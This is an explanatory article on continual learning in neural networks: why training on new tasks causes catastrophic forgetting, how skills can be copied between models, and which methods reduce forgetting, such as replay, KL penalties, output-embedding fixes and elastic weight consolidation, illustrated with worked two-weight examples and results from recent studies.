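# Continual Learning and the Copying of Skills Between Neural Networks

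## What it means to copy a skill from one network to another

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large collection of numbers that training sets. Anyone with the file of a trained network's weights can duplicate the network exactly. Adding one new ability to a network that already has many is much harder, because the new training can damage the old abilities. Researchers call this problem continual learning, which means learning from a sequence of tasks or experiences while keeping the results of earlier learning. A related question is whether one network can acquire another's ability without repeating all the same training. Both problems depend on how a network stores a skill. A skill here means the ability to do a kind of task, usually measured by performance on examples not used in training.

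### Weights and training

Each weight controls how strongly one unit of the network influences another. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, explains that weights start out random and that training gradually adjusts them until inputs lead to useful outputs. A single weight means almost nothing to a person. The Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples, and adds that even a specialist would struggle to work out from such numbers what a model was for. Transformer repeats an outside estimate that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion weights, which would fill two terabytes at two bytes each.

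A training step begins with an example. The network produces an output, and a formula turns the gap between that output and the wanted one into a single number, the error. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which tells for every weight how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The training program moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols:

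θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the error, ∇L is its gradient, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

Suppose a network has a single weight, w = 0.5, and multiplies its input by w. Given the input 2, it produces 1, but the target output is 3. If the error is the squared difference, it is 4 and its gradient is −8, so raising w lowers the error. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, one step moves w to 0.58, which raises the output to 1.16 and reduces the error to about 3.4. Training a large model means repeating this step many times, adjusting billions of weights at once. A language model trains on text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

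A base model is a trained network used as the starting point for later changes. Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on narrower data, and it has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or a human judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable relative to low-scoring ones.

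Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning use similar training steps. If y is an answer, R its score and p_θ(y) the probability that the model gives it, the simplest reinforcement learning step is θ ← θ + ηR∇log p_θ(y). Setting R to 1 gives the supervised step. The remaining difference is that y comes from someone else in SFT and from the model itself in reinforcement learning. Training on the model's own answers is called on-policy training.

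Fine-tuning can make up much of a model's training, although the word suggests a small adjustment. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, released a coding model named Composer 2. Cursor soon acknowledged that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, as saying that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. The added training gave Composer 2 different benchmark results from Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi weights.

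### Weights and context

A model's answer depends on its weights and on the text it is given, called its context. If p_θ(y | x) is the probability of answer y given context x, then training changes θ and a prompt changes x. Either change can make the model do something it did not do before. OpenAI's GPT-3 first showed in 2020 that a language model could pick up a task from its context alone, and developers have since made contexts much longer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in roughly two million tokens, which Transformer compares to 25 novels.

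Goedecke, in *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, likens context to short-term working memory. The model can use the information while it answers, but its weights don't change. Products that seem to remember their users store information outside the model. When Claude, Anthropic's model, recalls something from an earlier chat, surrounding software has saved a note in a database and put it back into the context. Telling the model that it did a good job doesn't change its weights either.

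Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems that adapt after release by where they keep the adaptation. A system can keep it in the context of a single session, where it vanishes when the session ends; in an external store that the system can consult in later sessions, such as chat memory or written "agent skills"; or in the weights. Context and external stores are in wide use, while weight changes after release are mostly still a research subject. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) write in *Language Models Need Sleep* that existing models have no effective way to move what they learn in context into their long-term weights.

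### Fixed weights between releases

Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, generally keep the same weights between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant. Its developer trains it, freezes its weights, evaluates it and deploys it, and users then work with the frozen version for months.

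This still appears to hold in December 2026. The clearest commitment is in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, which stated in late November that each model name refers to one fixed snapshot, that Anthropic does not change the weights behind an existing name, and that an updated version gets a new name. The software around the model, such as safety classifiers and request routing, can still change, so small shifts in behaviour do not prove that the weights have changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says developers can use snapshots that keep performance and behaviour consistent, which implies but does not promise fixed weights. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders cannot inspect the weights of a closed model. They agree with the observation in *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* that nobody yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale. Users instead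 get a new round of training every few weeks, plus retrieval, memory features and the like.

Fixed weights are a common practice, but the technology doesn't require them, and there are signs that the practice is changing. On 27 October 2026, Google researchers published a post on a "sleep" phase, in which a model stops taking input and transfers recent information into its weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* covers it as a design that might ship. A clearer exception to fixed weights is Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees whose customers connect an openly available model to their work applications. Inc. Russia reports that the platform gathers feedback on the model's performance and uses it to retrain the model automatically, and that the legal AI company Harvey is among the users.

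There are good reasons for this practice. A model that changed with every piece of user feedback would be easy to corrupt, and even well-meaning users could gradually undo its earlier training. Customers also want software that works the same way from day to day, as Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds an institutional reason. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, adversarial safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an external sign-off, all of which apply to one specific set of weights and no longer describe the model if those weights change.

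### Why a skill has no file of its own

Copying a whole network is trivial. The copy has every skill of the original, and nobody needs to know which weights are responsible for which skill. For example, Anthropic distributes Claude through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and guarantees in *The next generation of Claude Models* that models with the same snapshot date are identical on all of them.

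A single skill can't be copied as simply as a whole network, because it isn't stored in a separate part of the file. Training spreads what a network learns over many weights, and the weights used for one task overlap with those used for others. Someone who wanted only the model's ability to translate Portuguese could not cut out a block of numbers and paste it into another network. The same overlap causes catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on something new.

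In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators reported that GPT-6 Astra had directly edited the weights of a small language model. The edit changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The edit repaired a known fault in the small model, so most of the ability was probably already present, spread through the rest of the network, and the fault kept it from showing. The large gain from such a small edit therefore doesn't show that skills are stored in particular weights.

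Two weeks later, a group led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign described a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of its own weights. The best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. Neither experiment transferred a skill from one network to another, but they suggest that how widely a skill is spread over the weights is a matter of degree, and that tools for finding the relevant weights may improve.

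### Five cases of copying

People use "copying a skill" for several operations that place very different demands on the receiving model.

1. Duplicating the whole model. A company loads the same weight file onto a thousand servers, and each server can then do everything the original could.
2. Adding a patch to an identical base model. A hospital trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, to write discharge letters, and other hospitals attach it to their own copies of the same model.
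3. Merging two descendants of one base model. A team trains one copy of a model on contracts and another on programming, then combines the two sets of weights by arithmetic into a single model.
4. Moving a skill to a model with different weights. A small model trains on thousands of worked solutions that a large, unrelated model has produced.
5. Passing the skill on as text. One AI agent's written procedure for reconciling invoices goes into another agent's context when that task comes up.

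Duplicating a network produces clones. If two clones then train on different data, they become forks, which are copies whose weights have been updated separately. A patch made for one fork may work poorly on the other.

Patches and merging both rely on models that share a base. When two models are fine-tuned from the same base, each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, so it makes sense to subtract and add their weights. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives a task vector, τ = θ_tuned − θ_base, and the simplest merge of skills A and B is θ_base + τ_A + τ_B. This merge may not work, since the two task vectors may change the same weights in opposite directions.

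When two networks start from different random numbers, their weights do not correspond position by position. Even if the networks have the same design and compute the same thing, their internal units can be in a different order. The usual way to copy a skill between such networks is distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Distillation does not require access to the first model's weights, so a competitor can attempt it from outside. Developers defend against this. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* page, which also covers the later Opus 5.5, lists anti-distillation measures among the newer model's safeguards.

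Text belongs on the list for practical reasons. A skill file (written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task needs them) can make a model succeed at a task it used to fail, and OpenAI lists "skills" among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports. Including text is debatable, though, because the receiving model's weights do not change and the instructions help only as far as the model can already follow them.

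### Four tests for a method

To compare methods as different as these, it helps to ask the same four questions of each.

The share of a skill that has been copied can be calculated from the two models' test scores. Suppose the source model scores 80% on a set of unseen problems, and the receiving model scores 40% before the transfer and 70% after it. The receiver has gained 30 of the 40 points it lacked, or three quarters. In general, the share is (after − before) / (source − before). The problems have to be new to the receiver, because a model can do well on familiar ones if it has memorised the answers. In the Illinois experiment, the model practised on a pool of 3,000 problems, and the researchers measured the result on 490 others.

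The abilities a network loses when it is given a new skill are harder to measure than the skill it gains, because the tester has to guess where to look. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* warns that a small fine-tune can degrade capabilities the user never thought to test. The network can also lose habits that nobody would call skills. Pacchiardi and colleagues list the erosion of a model's safety behaviour among the ways a learning system can go wrong, and this may happen without lowering any of the model's test scores.

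Copying a skill from one network to another takes computing time and training examples. A skill file also takes up context every time an agent loads it, whereas a change to the weights adds no text to later prompts. But a changed model needs to be tested again, which *In-Cell Learning* ranks above computing time as the main obstacle to updating a model in service.

A patch works only on the exact weights it was made for, or on very similar ones, while a skill file works with any model that can read and follow it. Ownership further limits which models can receive a skill, because someone without a closed model's weights can change them only through whatever fine-tuning service its developer offers.

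Judging a way of copying a skill takes more than one question, as duplicating the whole model shows. Duplication copies the skill perfectly and requires little more than storage and bandwidth. But the receiving machine needs enough memory to run the model, and if the copy replaces an existing model, any skills that only the old model had are lost.

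## Why learning something new damages what a network already knew

Training on a new task changes weights that older tasks also depend on, and the training algorithm calculates each change using only the new task's error. The resulting damage can occur even in a network with two weights.

### A network with two weights

Let the network's output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are its inputs. Task A has one example, the input (1, 1) with the target 2. The weights (1, 1) solve it, since 1 + 1 = 2.

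Task B also has one example, the input (1, 0) with the target 3. With the weights at (1, 1), the output is 1, which is 2 too low. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × (output − target) × (x₁, x₂), which is (−4, 0) here, so training raises w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (1.4, 1), and further steps bring them to (3, 1). The network now gives the correct output of 3 on task B, but on task A it gives 3 + 1 = 4, twice the correct output.

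The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) give 3 on B and 3 − 1 = 2 on A. The weights that solve A form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, those that solve B form the line w₁ = 3, and the two lines cross at (3, −1). Training on B alone moved the weights from a point on A's line to the nearest point on B's line, which was not on A's line. If the training had alternated between the two examples, the error on A would have pushed w₂ down as w₁ went up, and the weights would have settled at (3, −1).

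The damage a step does depends on how the new and old inputs relate. A step on a new example changes the weights by some multiple c of the new input, so it changes the output on the old example by c × (x_new · x_old), where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For A and B the dot product is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, so A's output rises by the same amount as B's.

Task C has the input (1, −1) and the target 4. The dot product of C's input with A's is 1 − 1 = 0, so the two inputs are orthogonal. Training on C moves the weights from (1, 1) to (3, −1), where C's output is 3 + 1 = 4. A's output stays at 2 throughout.

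For a large network, the same rule holds approximately as long as each step is small. If f_old is the output on an old example and L_new is the error on a new one, a training step changes f_old by about −η∇f_old · ∇L_new. The two gradients have billions of entries and may be almost orthogonal, but small changes over thousands of steps can still add up and worsen performance on the old task. When the changes happen to go the right way, training on the new task improves performance on the old one, which researchers call backward transfer.

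### Overlap, stability and plasticity

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. The network quickly lost the first set of sums as it learned the second. People who learn a second set of sums may mix some of them up, but they don't forget the whole first set, so the result was evidence against such networks as models of human memory.

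Robert French's review *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1999) attributes the loss to overlapping representations. A network represents each input as a pattern of activity over many units, and different inputs share some of those units. New training changes the weights attached to the shared units, which also changes every older pattern that uses them. The overlap also makes these networks useful because it lets them generalise. A network trained on dogs can predict something about wolves because the two patterns have much in common. Giving every fact its own units would reduce both forgetting and generalisation.

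This is one form of what Stephen Grossberg named the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which a learning system has to change enough to learn new things but stay fixed enough to keep old ones. With a step size of zero, the two-weight network keeps everything it learned about task A but learns nothing about task B.

A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in the Nature paper *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks on long sequences of tasks, many of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. Standard networks got worse at learning the later tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, which destroys old abilities, and either can occur without the other. The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting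 a small fraction of little-used units to random values.

In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues argued that several independent mechanisms make a network less able to learn, so fixing one often isn't enough. They got good results by combining two standard techniques, one that keeps the activity inside the network on a steady scale and one that keeps the weights small. Much of this research uses fairly small networks and very long task sequences, so it is unclear whether a few rounds of fine-tuning would bring a large language model to the same state.

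### Twenty invented facts

Forgetting is easy to produce in a current language model. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty invented facts, one after another, into Qwen3 models. One was that zorvathine is a metal that melts below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a LoRA adapter, merged it into the weights, and began the next fact from the changed model. They then tested the model with new questions. Some asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, such as whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

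The experiment compared two kinds of training data. Repeated-statement training shows the model the same statement of a fact over and over in two fixed formats. Varied-example training uses 24 different texts about the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and scenes where the fact has consequences.

After training on repeated statements of a single fact, the model could often recite the fact but not reason with it. The share of answers that stated the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question. Training on varied examples instead narrowed this gap to 3 or 4 points. Eight times as much training on the repeated statement did not consistently improve performance on questions that required the model to use the fact.

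After training the model on all twenty facts, the researchers tested it on the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples. For a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. After only twenty facts, then, the model had forgotten much of what it had learned, even with the better method.

The group also tried distillation, where the teacher was a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt. After training on answers the teacher wrote, the student could still answer 13% of the earlier questions. After training on its own answers (on-policy training), it could still answer 27% or 31%, depending on the error formula. Both methods did worse than plain supervised fine-tuning on varied examples.

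A further experiment varied how the model learned a fact independently of how it learned later ones. The researchers taught the model one original fact, using either kind of data, and then ten later facts, again using either kind. They repeated this with 24 original facts.

| Correct answers about the original fact | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
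| Original fact from repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact from varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing the data for the later facts raised retention of the original fact by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Changing the data for the original fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1). If the same holds for skills, someone who adds a skill to a model can't ensure that it lasts by training it thoroughly, because whether the model keeps the skill depends on the next person's training data.

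The two-weight example suggests making each update orthogonal to the earlier ones to reduce forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues tested a version of this by penalising overlap between the input directions that successive adapters use. The average overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). Accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit.

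This may be because the adapters barely overlapped to begin with. Qwen3-4B represents each token with 2,560 numbers, and two random sets of 16 directions in a space of that size overlap by about 0.006. The adapters started at about that level, so the penalty had little to remove. The damage must have come from something this measure doesn't capture, such as questions about different facts passing through the same later layers.

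Some of the lost facts left traces. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to a standard sentence stating each fact, before and after training. In the 54 cases in the repeated-statement runs where the model failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original rise in the sentence's log-probability remained. Of the wrong answers, 68.8% contained material from a fact that the model had learned later, so a question about zorvathine might produce an answer about another invention. This suggests that the newer facts had displaced the older ones as answers without fully erasing them, although the researchers didn't show that the old answers could be recovered.

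Training also damaged the model more generally. After it had been taught twenty facts through varied examples, its score on 100 ordinary questions, mostly on mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. This broader decline may explain why it forgot some of the facts.

Part of the advantage of varied examples may come from smaller updates. Repeated statements moved the weights further than varied examples did, and forgetting tends to increase with the distance an update moves the model (KL divergence is one measure of this distance). Most of the invented facts also contradict what the model learned in earlier training, which makes them harder to learn than ordinary news.

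All four authors work at Base Labs and list addresses at Baseten, a company that sells infrastructure for running AI models. The main results, including the 1% and the 46%, come from a model with 4 billion weights. The largest model in the study has 8 billion, far fewer than frontier models have.

### Forgetting in released models

Developers put their models through several rounds of further training before release, and the released models still know a great deal. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured how much models forget during this post-training. They tested almost 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after some stage of training, on about 100 sets of questions.

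An average score can hide forgetting. For example, a model can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training, even though it now gets ten wrong that it used to get right and ten right that it used to get wrong. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the answers question by question. They count a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as backward transfer.

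Forgetting measured with multiple-choice questions needs a correction for guessing, because a network can guess right before training and wrong afterwards. If each question has k options and accuracy is a before training and b after it, guessing alone should turn a fraction (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1) of the answers from right to wrong. With four options and 80% accuracy both times, that is 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%. Subtracting this lowers the forgetting in the example from 10% to 8.7%.

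The paper calls forgetting between 10% and 20% moderate, and most of the totals fall below that range. In the following selection, the "known before" column is the share of questions the earlier model could answer, with the same correction for guessing.

| Training | Resulting model | Known before | Forgotten | Newly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B | 58.6% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
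| Continued training on code | Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 60.4% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Continued training on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math, 7B | 60.4% | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1, 32B | 74.3% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker2, 32B | 74.3% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Reasoning, large mathematics dataset | OpenMath2, 8B | 54.5% | 28.8% | 4.2% |

The percentages of forgotten answers are shares of all the questions. As a share of what each model knew beforehand, the instruction-tuned Qwen model lost about 14% and OpenMath2 lost more than half. Losses also vary by category. After instruction tuning, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B forgot 10.8% overall but 25.3% in the "culture" category, which contains questions on sports and films.

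Among the reasoning models, those trained on a mixture of subjects generally forgot less than those trained only on mathematics or code. There was no systematic difference in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the models also differed in data, size and starting point, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in how models formatted their answers. Models that had trained on code sometimes put a correct answer inside a program, where the scoring software missed it, and others answered with a number when the test required a letter. The researchers used example prompts and a second language model to catch many of these cases, but they acknowledge that their measure can't always distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that the question didn't elicit. O'Neill and colleagues had the same difficulty with their traces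 of forgotten facts.

Harmon and colleagues also tried to undo forgetting by merging, which here meant taking a weighted average of a model's weights before and after training. This didn't work reliably. When they merged OpenThinker3 with the model it came from, the merged model often repeated itself endlessly and lost 40 to 50 percent of what the earlier model had known. Merging the first OpenThinker model gave a slight overall gain.

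OpenThinker3 probably merged badly because training had moved its weights so far. The task vector was 1.8% as long as the vector of original weights for the first OpenThinker, just over 20% for OpenThinker3 and 87% for Qwen2.5 Coder, which also merged badly. The two-weight network shows how an average can fail. The weights (1, 1) solve A and (3, 1) solve B, but their average, (2, 1), gives 3 on A and 2 on B, both wrong. The test covered only merges of two models, whereas other researchers often combine eight or more.

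### Why the two studies differ

The breadth of the new training data probably accounts for much of the difference between the studies. O'Neill and colleagues updated the weights on one fact at a time, with a single example in each training step, so the data had no other examples to correct an update that harmed something else. A large mixed dataset covers many of the model's existing abilities, so examples that need an old ability can correct damage to it, as alternating between A and B would have done in the two-weight network. This explanation fits the results of both studies, since varied examples worked better than repeated statements in one, and mixed reasoning data worked better than pure mathematics in the other.

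The tests also differed. The invented facts came from only a few training steps, while the knowledge that Harmon and colleagues tested came from the model's original training on an enormous amount of text. Most of their questions were multiple choice, and recognising an answer is easier than producing one. But sequential writing damaged old knowledge too, lowering the score on ordinary questions from 81.0% to 62.3%, so the fragility of the new facts can't be the whole explanation.

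Selection may also help explain the low figures for released models. Developers usually discard training runs that badly damage a model, so these figures describe what careful teams achieve after trial and error. An untested update could do much worse. Adding one narrow skill to a finished model looks more like the invented-facts experiment or OpenMath2 than a broad round of post-training.

### Damage from words that never appear

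In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced a large part of forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in the new training data.

A language model's final layer has a row of weights, the output embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each row by h, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training raises the score of the token that came next and lowers all the others. For a token t that did not come next, the gradient for its row is p_t h, where p_t is the probability the model gave it. If a model trained on English is then trained only on Korean text, almost all the updates to the rows for many English tokens lower those tokens' scores.

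Each push is tiny, and with the plain training step from the two-weight example it would hardly matter. But language models usually train with an optimiser called Adam, which rescales the step for every weight:

step = −η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, √v is the gradient's typical size, and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If a gradient is small but always points the same way, m is about as large as √v, so the fraction is close to 1 and the weight takes nearly a full step. For example, when √v is 5 × 10⁻⁸, the weight takes 83% of a full step. If ε is 10⁻⁴ instead, it takes only 0.05%.

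Han and colleagues checked this by training six models of up to 1.4 billion weights on Korean text while freezing one group of weights at a time. They measured forgetting as the rise in prediction error on English text and code. In five of the models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean as well as they did with nothing frozen. Freezing an equal number of weights in the body of the network removed 0.4% to 12.3%. The sixth and smallest model collapsed at the test's learning rate.

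The fix is to raise ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone. It was tested on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. In the seven that trained stably, all with at least 410 million weights, it removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting without reducing learning by more than the normal variation between runs. Ordinary training on Korean reduced the 410-million-weight model's probability for the correct next token in the old kinds of text by about half on average. With the fix, the reduction was about 31%. For the 12-billion-weight model, the reduction was about 10% without the fix and about 3% with it.

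For the smaller of those two models, however, the reduction in forgetting ranged from 4.6% to 46.6% across six runs with slightly different test text.

A developer can estimate the risk before training by counting tokens. The researchers measured how often text of the old kind used tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the 410-million-weight model, such tokens made up 34% of the old text when the new data was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean, and forgetting rose in the same order. The count ranks datasets by risk for a given model but doesn't predict how much the model will forget.

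The fix has to be applied during training. Removing the drift from the output embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss. The fix also does little when the new data use familiar words. On a set of English instructions, it removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, most of which in this case came from the internal layers. Freezing some of those layers helped more but slowed the learning of new material, because the old knowledge and the new learning depended on the same weights.

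Drifting output embeddings can't explain the loss of the invented facts either. In the main experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, the adapters changed only internal layers, not the output embeddings, and the model still forgot the facts.

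## Training methods that add a skill while keeping the old ones

The two-weight network could have learned task B without losing task A if its training had alternated between the two examples. Developers of large models often can't mix old and new data this way because they lack the old training data or can't tell which parts of it matter. Replay puts old examples, or imitations of them, back into the training data. Other methods penalise changes to important weights, train the model on its own answers, or store new material in parts of the network that old skills rarely use.

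### Replay

Replay needs the new examples and a supply of text resembling what the model learned from earlier. Every training step then lowers a combination of two errors:

L_total = L_new + λL_replay

λ sets how much the old text counts. For the two-weight network with λ = 1, the total is (w₁ − 3)² + (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero at (3, −1), the weights that solve both tasks.

OpenAI used a form of replay in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on some older language tests. Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training greatly reduced these drops.

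The replay error can take two forms, which Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, compared. The usual next-token error depends on the probability that the model gives to the token that came next in the old text. The alternative compares all of the model's next-token probabilities with those of a frozen copy made before the new training, using KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

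Here p(y) is the frozen copy's probability for token y, and q(y) is the current model's. If the frozen copy gives two tokens 50% each and the current model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It is zero when the two models' probabilities match. The order of p and q matters, since swapping them gives about 0.37.

Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its mathematics but worsened its predictions on the web text. Replay with the KL penalty caused the least forgetting, and replay with the next-token error caused only slightly more. A LoRA adapter learned less mathematics and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

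### Replay without the old data

Companies that release a model's weights usually keep its training data private. A language model can generate a substitute, because its output resembles the text it learned from. In a small demonstration, Marek and colleagues taught a network with 2 million weights four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits of the sum). Before each new task, they froze a copy of the network and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. The network forgot nothing when trained with these examples, but its accuracy on old tasks collapsed without them. In the experiment with web text and mathematics, self-generated text also worked as well as real text.

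A chat model is a harder case, since it normally responds to a user's question and nobody has a list of questions that covers everything it has learned. When given only the marker that opens a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated text like its original training data, including the start of a clinical trial report, a passage on Cinderella and a Python program.

They used such text as replay while training the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. With the KL penalty, the model's scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell. Text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3, worked equally well with the KL penalty, but with the next-token error it made forgetting worse than no replay did. This is probably because the next-token error trained the model on more unfamiliar text, whereas the KL penalty only kept its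 existing predictions from changing.

Replay may protect only the skills it rehearses. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-4B. They had a frozen copy of the model generate questions and answers from descriptions of four old tasks (general knowledge, school mathematics, everyday situations and yes-or-no reading questions). They mixed these with examples of a new task, identifying a writer's stance on a topic, and then measured accuracy on four other tasks left out of the replay.

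| Replay used with the new task | Average change on the four omitted tasks |
|---|---|
| None | −4.34 points |
| One old task | −3.99 points |
| Four old tasks, real examples | +0.86 points |
| Four old tasks, self-generated examples | +1.07 points |

Accuracy on the new task rose by almost 28 points in every case. Rehearsing a single task did little to protect skills on other tasks, but rehearsing a modest range of tasks protected skills outside that range.

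The model could also help choose what to rehearse. Cho and colleagues let Qwen3-4B rehearse only two of the four old tasks, which it chose based on a description of the new task, answering medical questions. After training, it still correctly answered 95.7% of the questions it had previously got right in the two tasks it left out, compared with 92.9% when the choice was random. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights gained nothing from choosing the tasks themselves.

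### Capacity, speed and the training budget

Replay can't free up capacity in a full network. Standard language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. Marek and colleagues trained two models with 6 million weights on English and Spanish, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then gave both more Spanish, with a KL penalty to protect the English. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, and a stronger penalty prevented both changes.

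Developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight because small models are cheap to run. These models may be the hardest to add skills to. However, Marek and colleagues inferred a model's spare capacity from its size and length of training, and didn't measure the information stored in its weights.

A low learning rate also reduces forgetting, but halving the rate eventually means doubling the number of training steps. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate and reach the same Spanish performance in much less time, with little forgetting.

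Cho and colleagues found that a high learning rate can harm the new skill too. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 examples of the stance task for one pass. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, accuracy on the stance task rose by 12.0 points, and the model kept 97.0% of its earlier correct answers on other tasks. At 10⁻⁵, accuracy on the stance task fell by 2.1 points, and the model kept only 32.9% of those earlier answers. These figures are averages of only two runs.

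Replay adds text to every training step. By default, Marek and colleagues used one replay example for every four new ones, and their KL penalty also required running the frozen copy. If the total number of examples is fixed, replay replaces new examples. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical examples with replay, the largest drop on an omitted task shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain on medical questions also shrank, from 1.17 to 0.49 points.

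### Penalties on changing the weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects an old task without replaying its data. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), where they tested it on altered images of digits and on Atari games. After task A, the method saves each weight's value wᵢ* and estimates its importance Fᵢ from how strongly the network's predictions on A respond to it. (Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of a table called the Fisher information matrix.) Training on task B then lowers

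L_B + Σᵢ (λ/2)Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

so that moving an important weight costs more than moving an unimportant one.

In the two-weight network, the saved weights are (1, 1). Both inputs of task A are 1, so the two weights matter equally and F = (1, 1). With λ = 2, the loss is

(w₁ − 3)² + (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²

The first two terms balance at w₁ = 2, and the third keeps w₂ at 1. At (2, 1) the network outputs 2 on task B, where the target is 3, and 3 on task A, where the target is 2, so it solves neither task. No other value of λ would solve both, because task B requires w₁ = 3, while task A requires w₁ = 1 as long as w₂ stays at 1.

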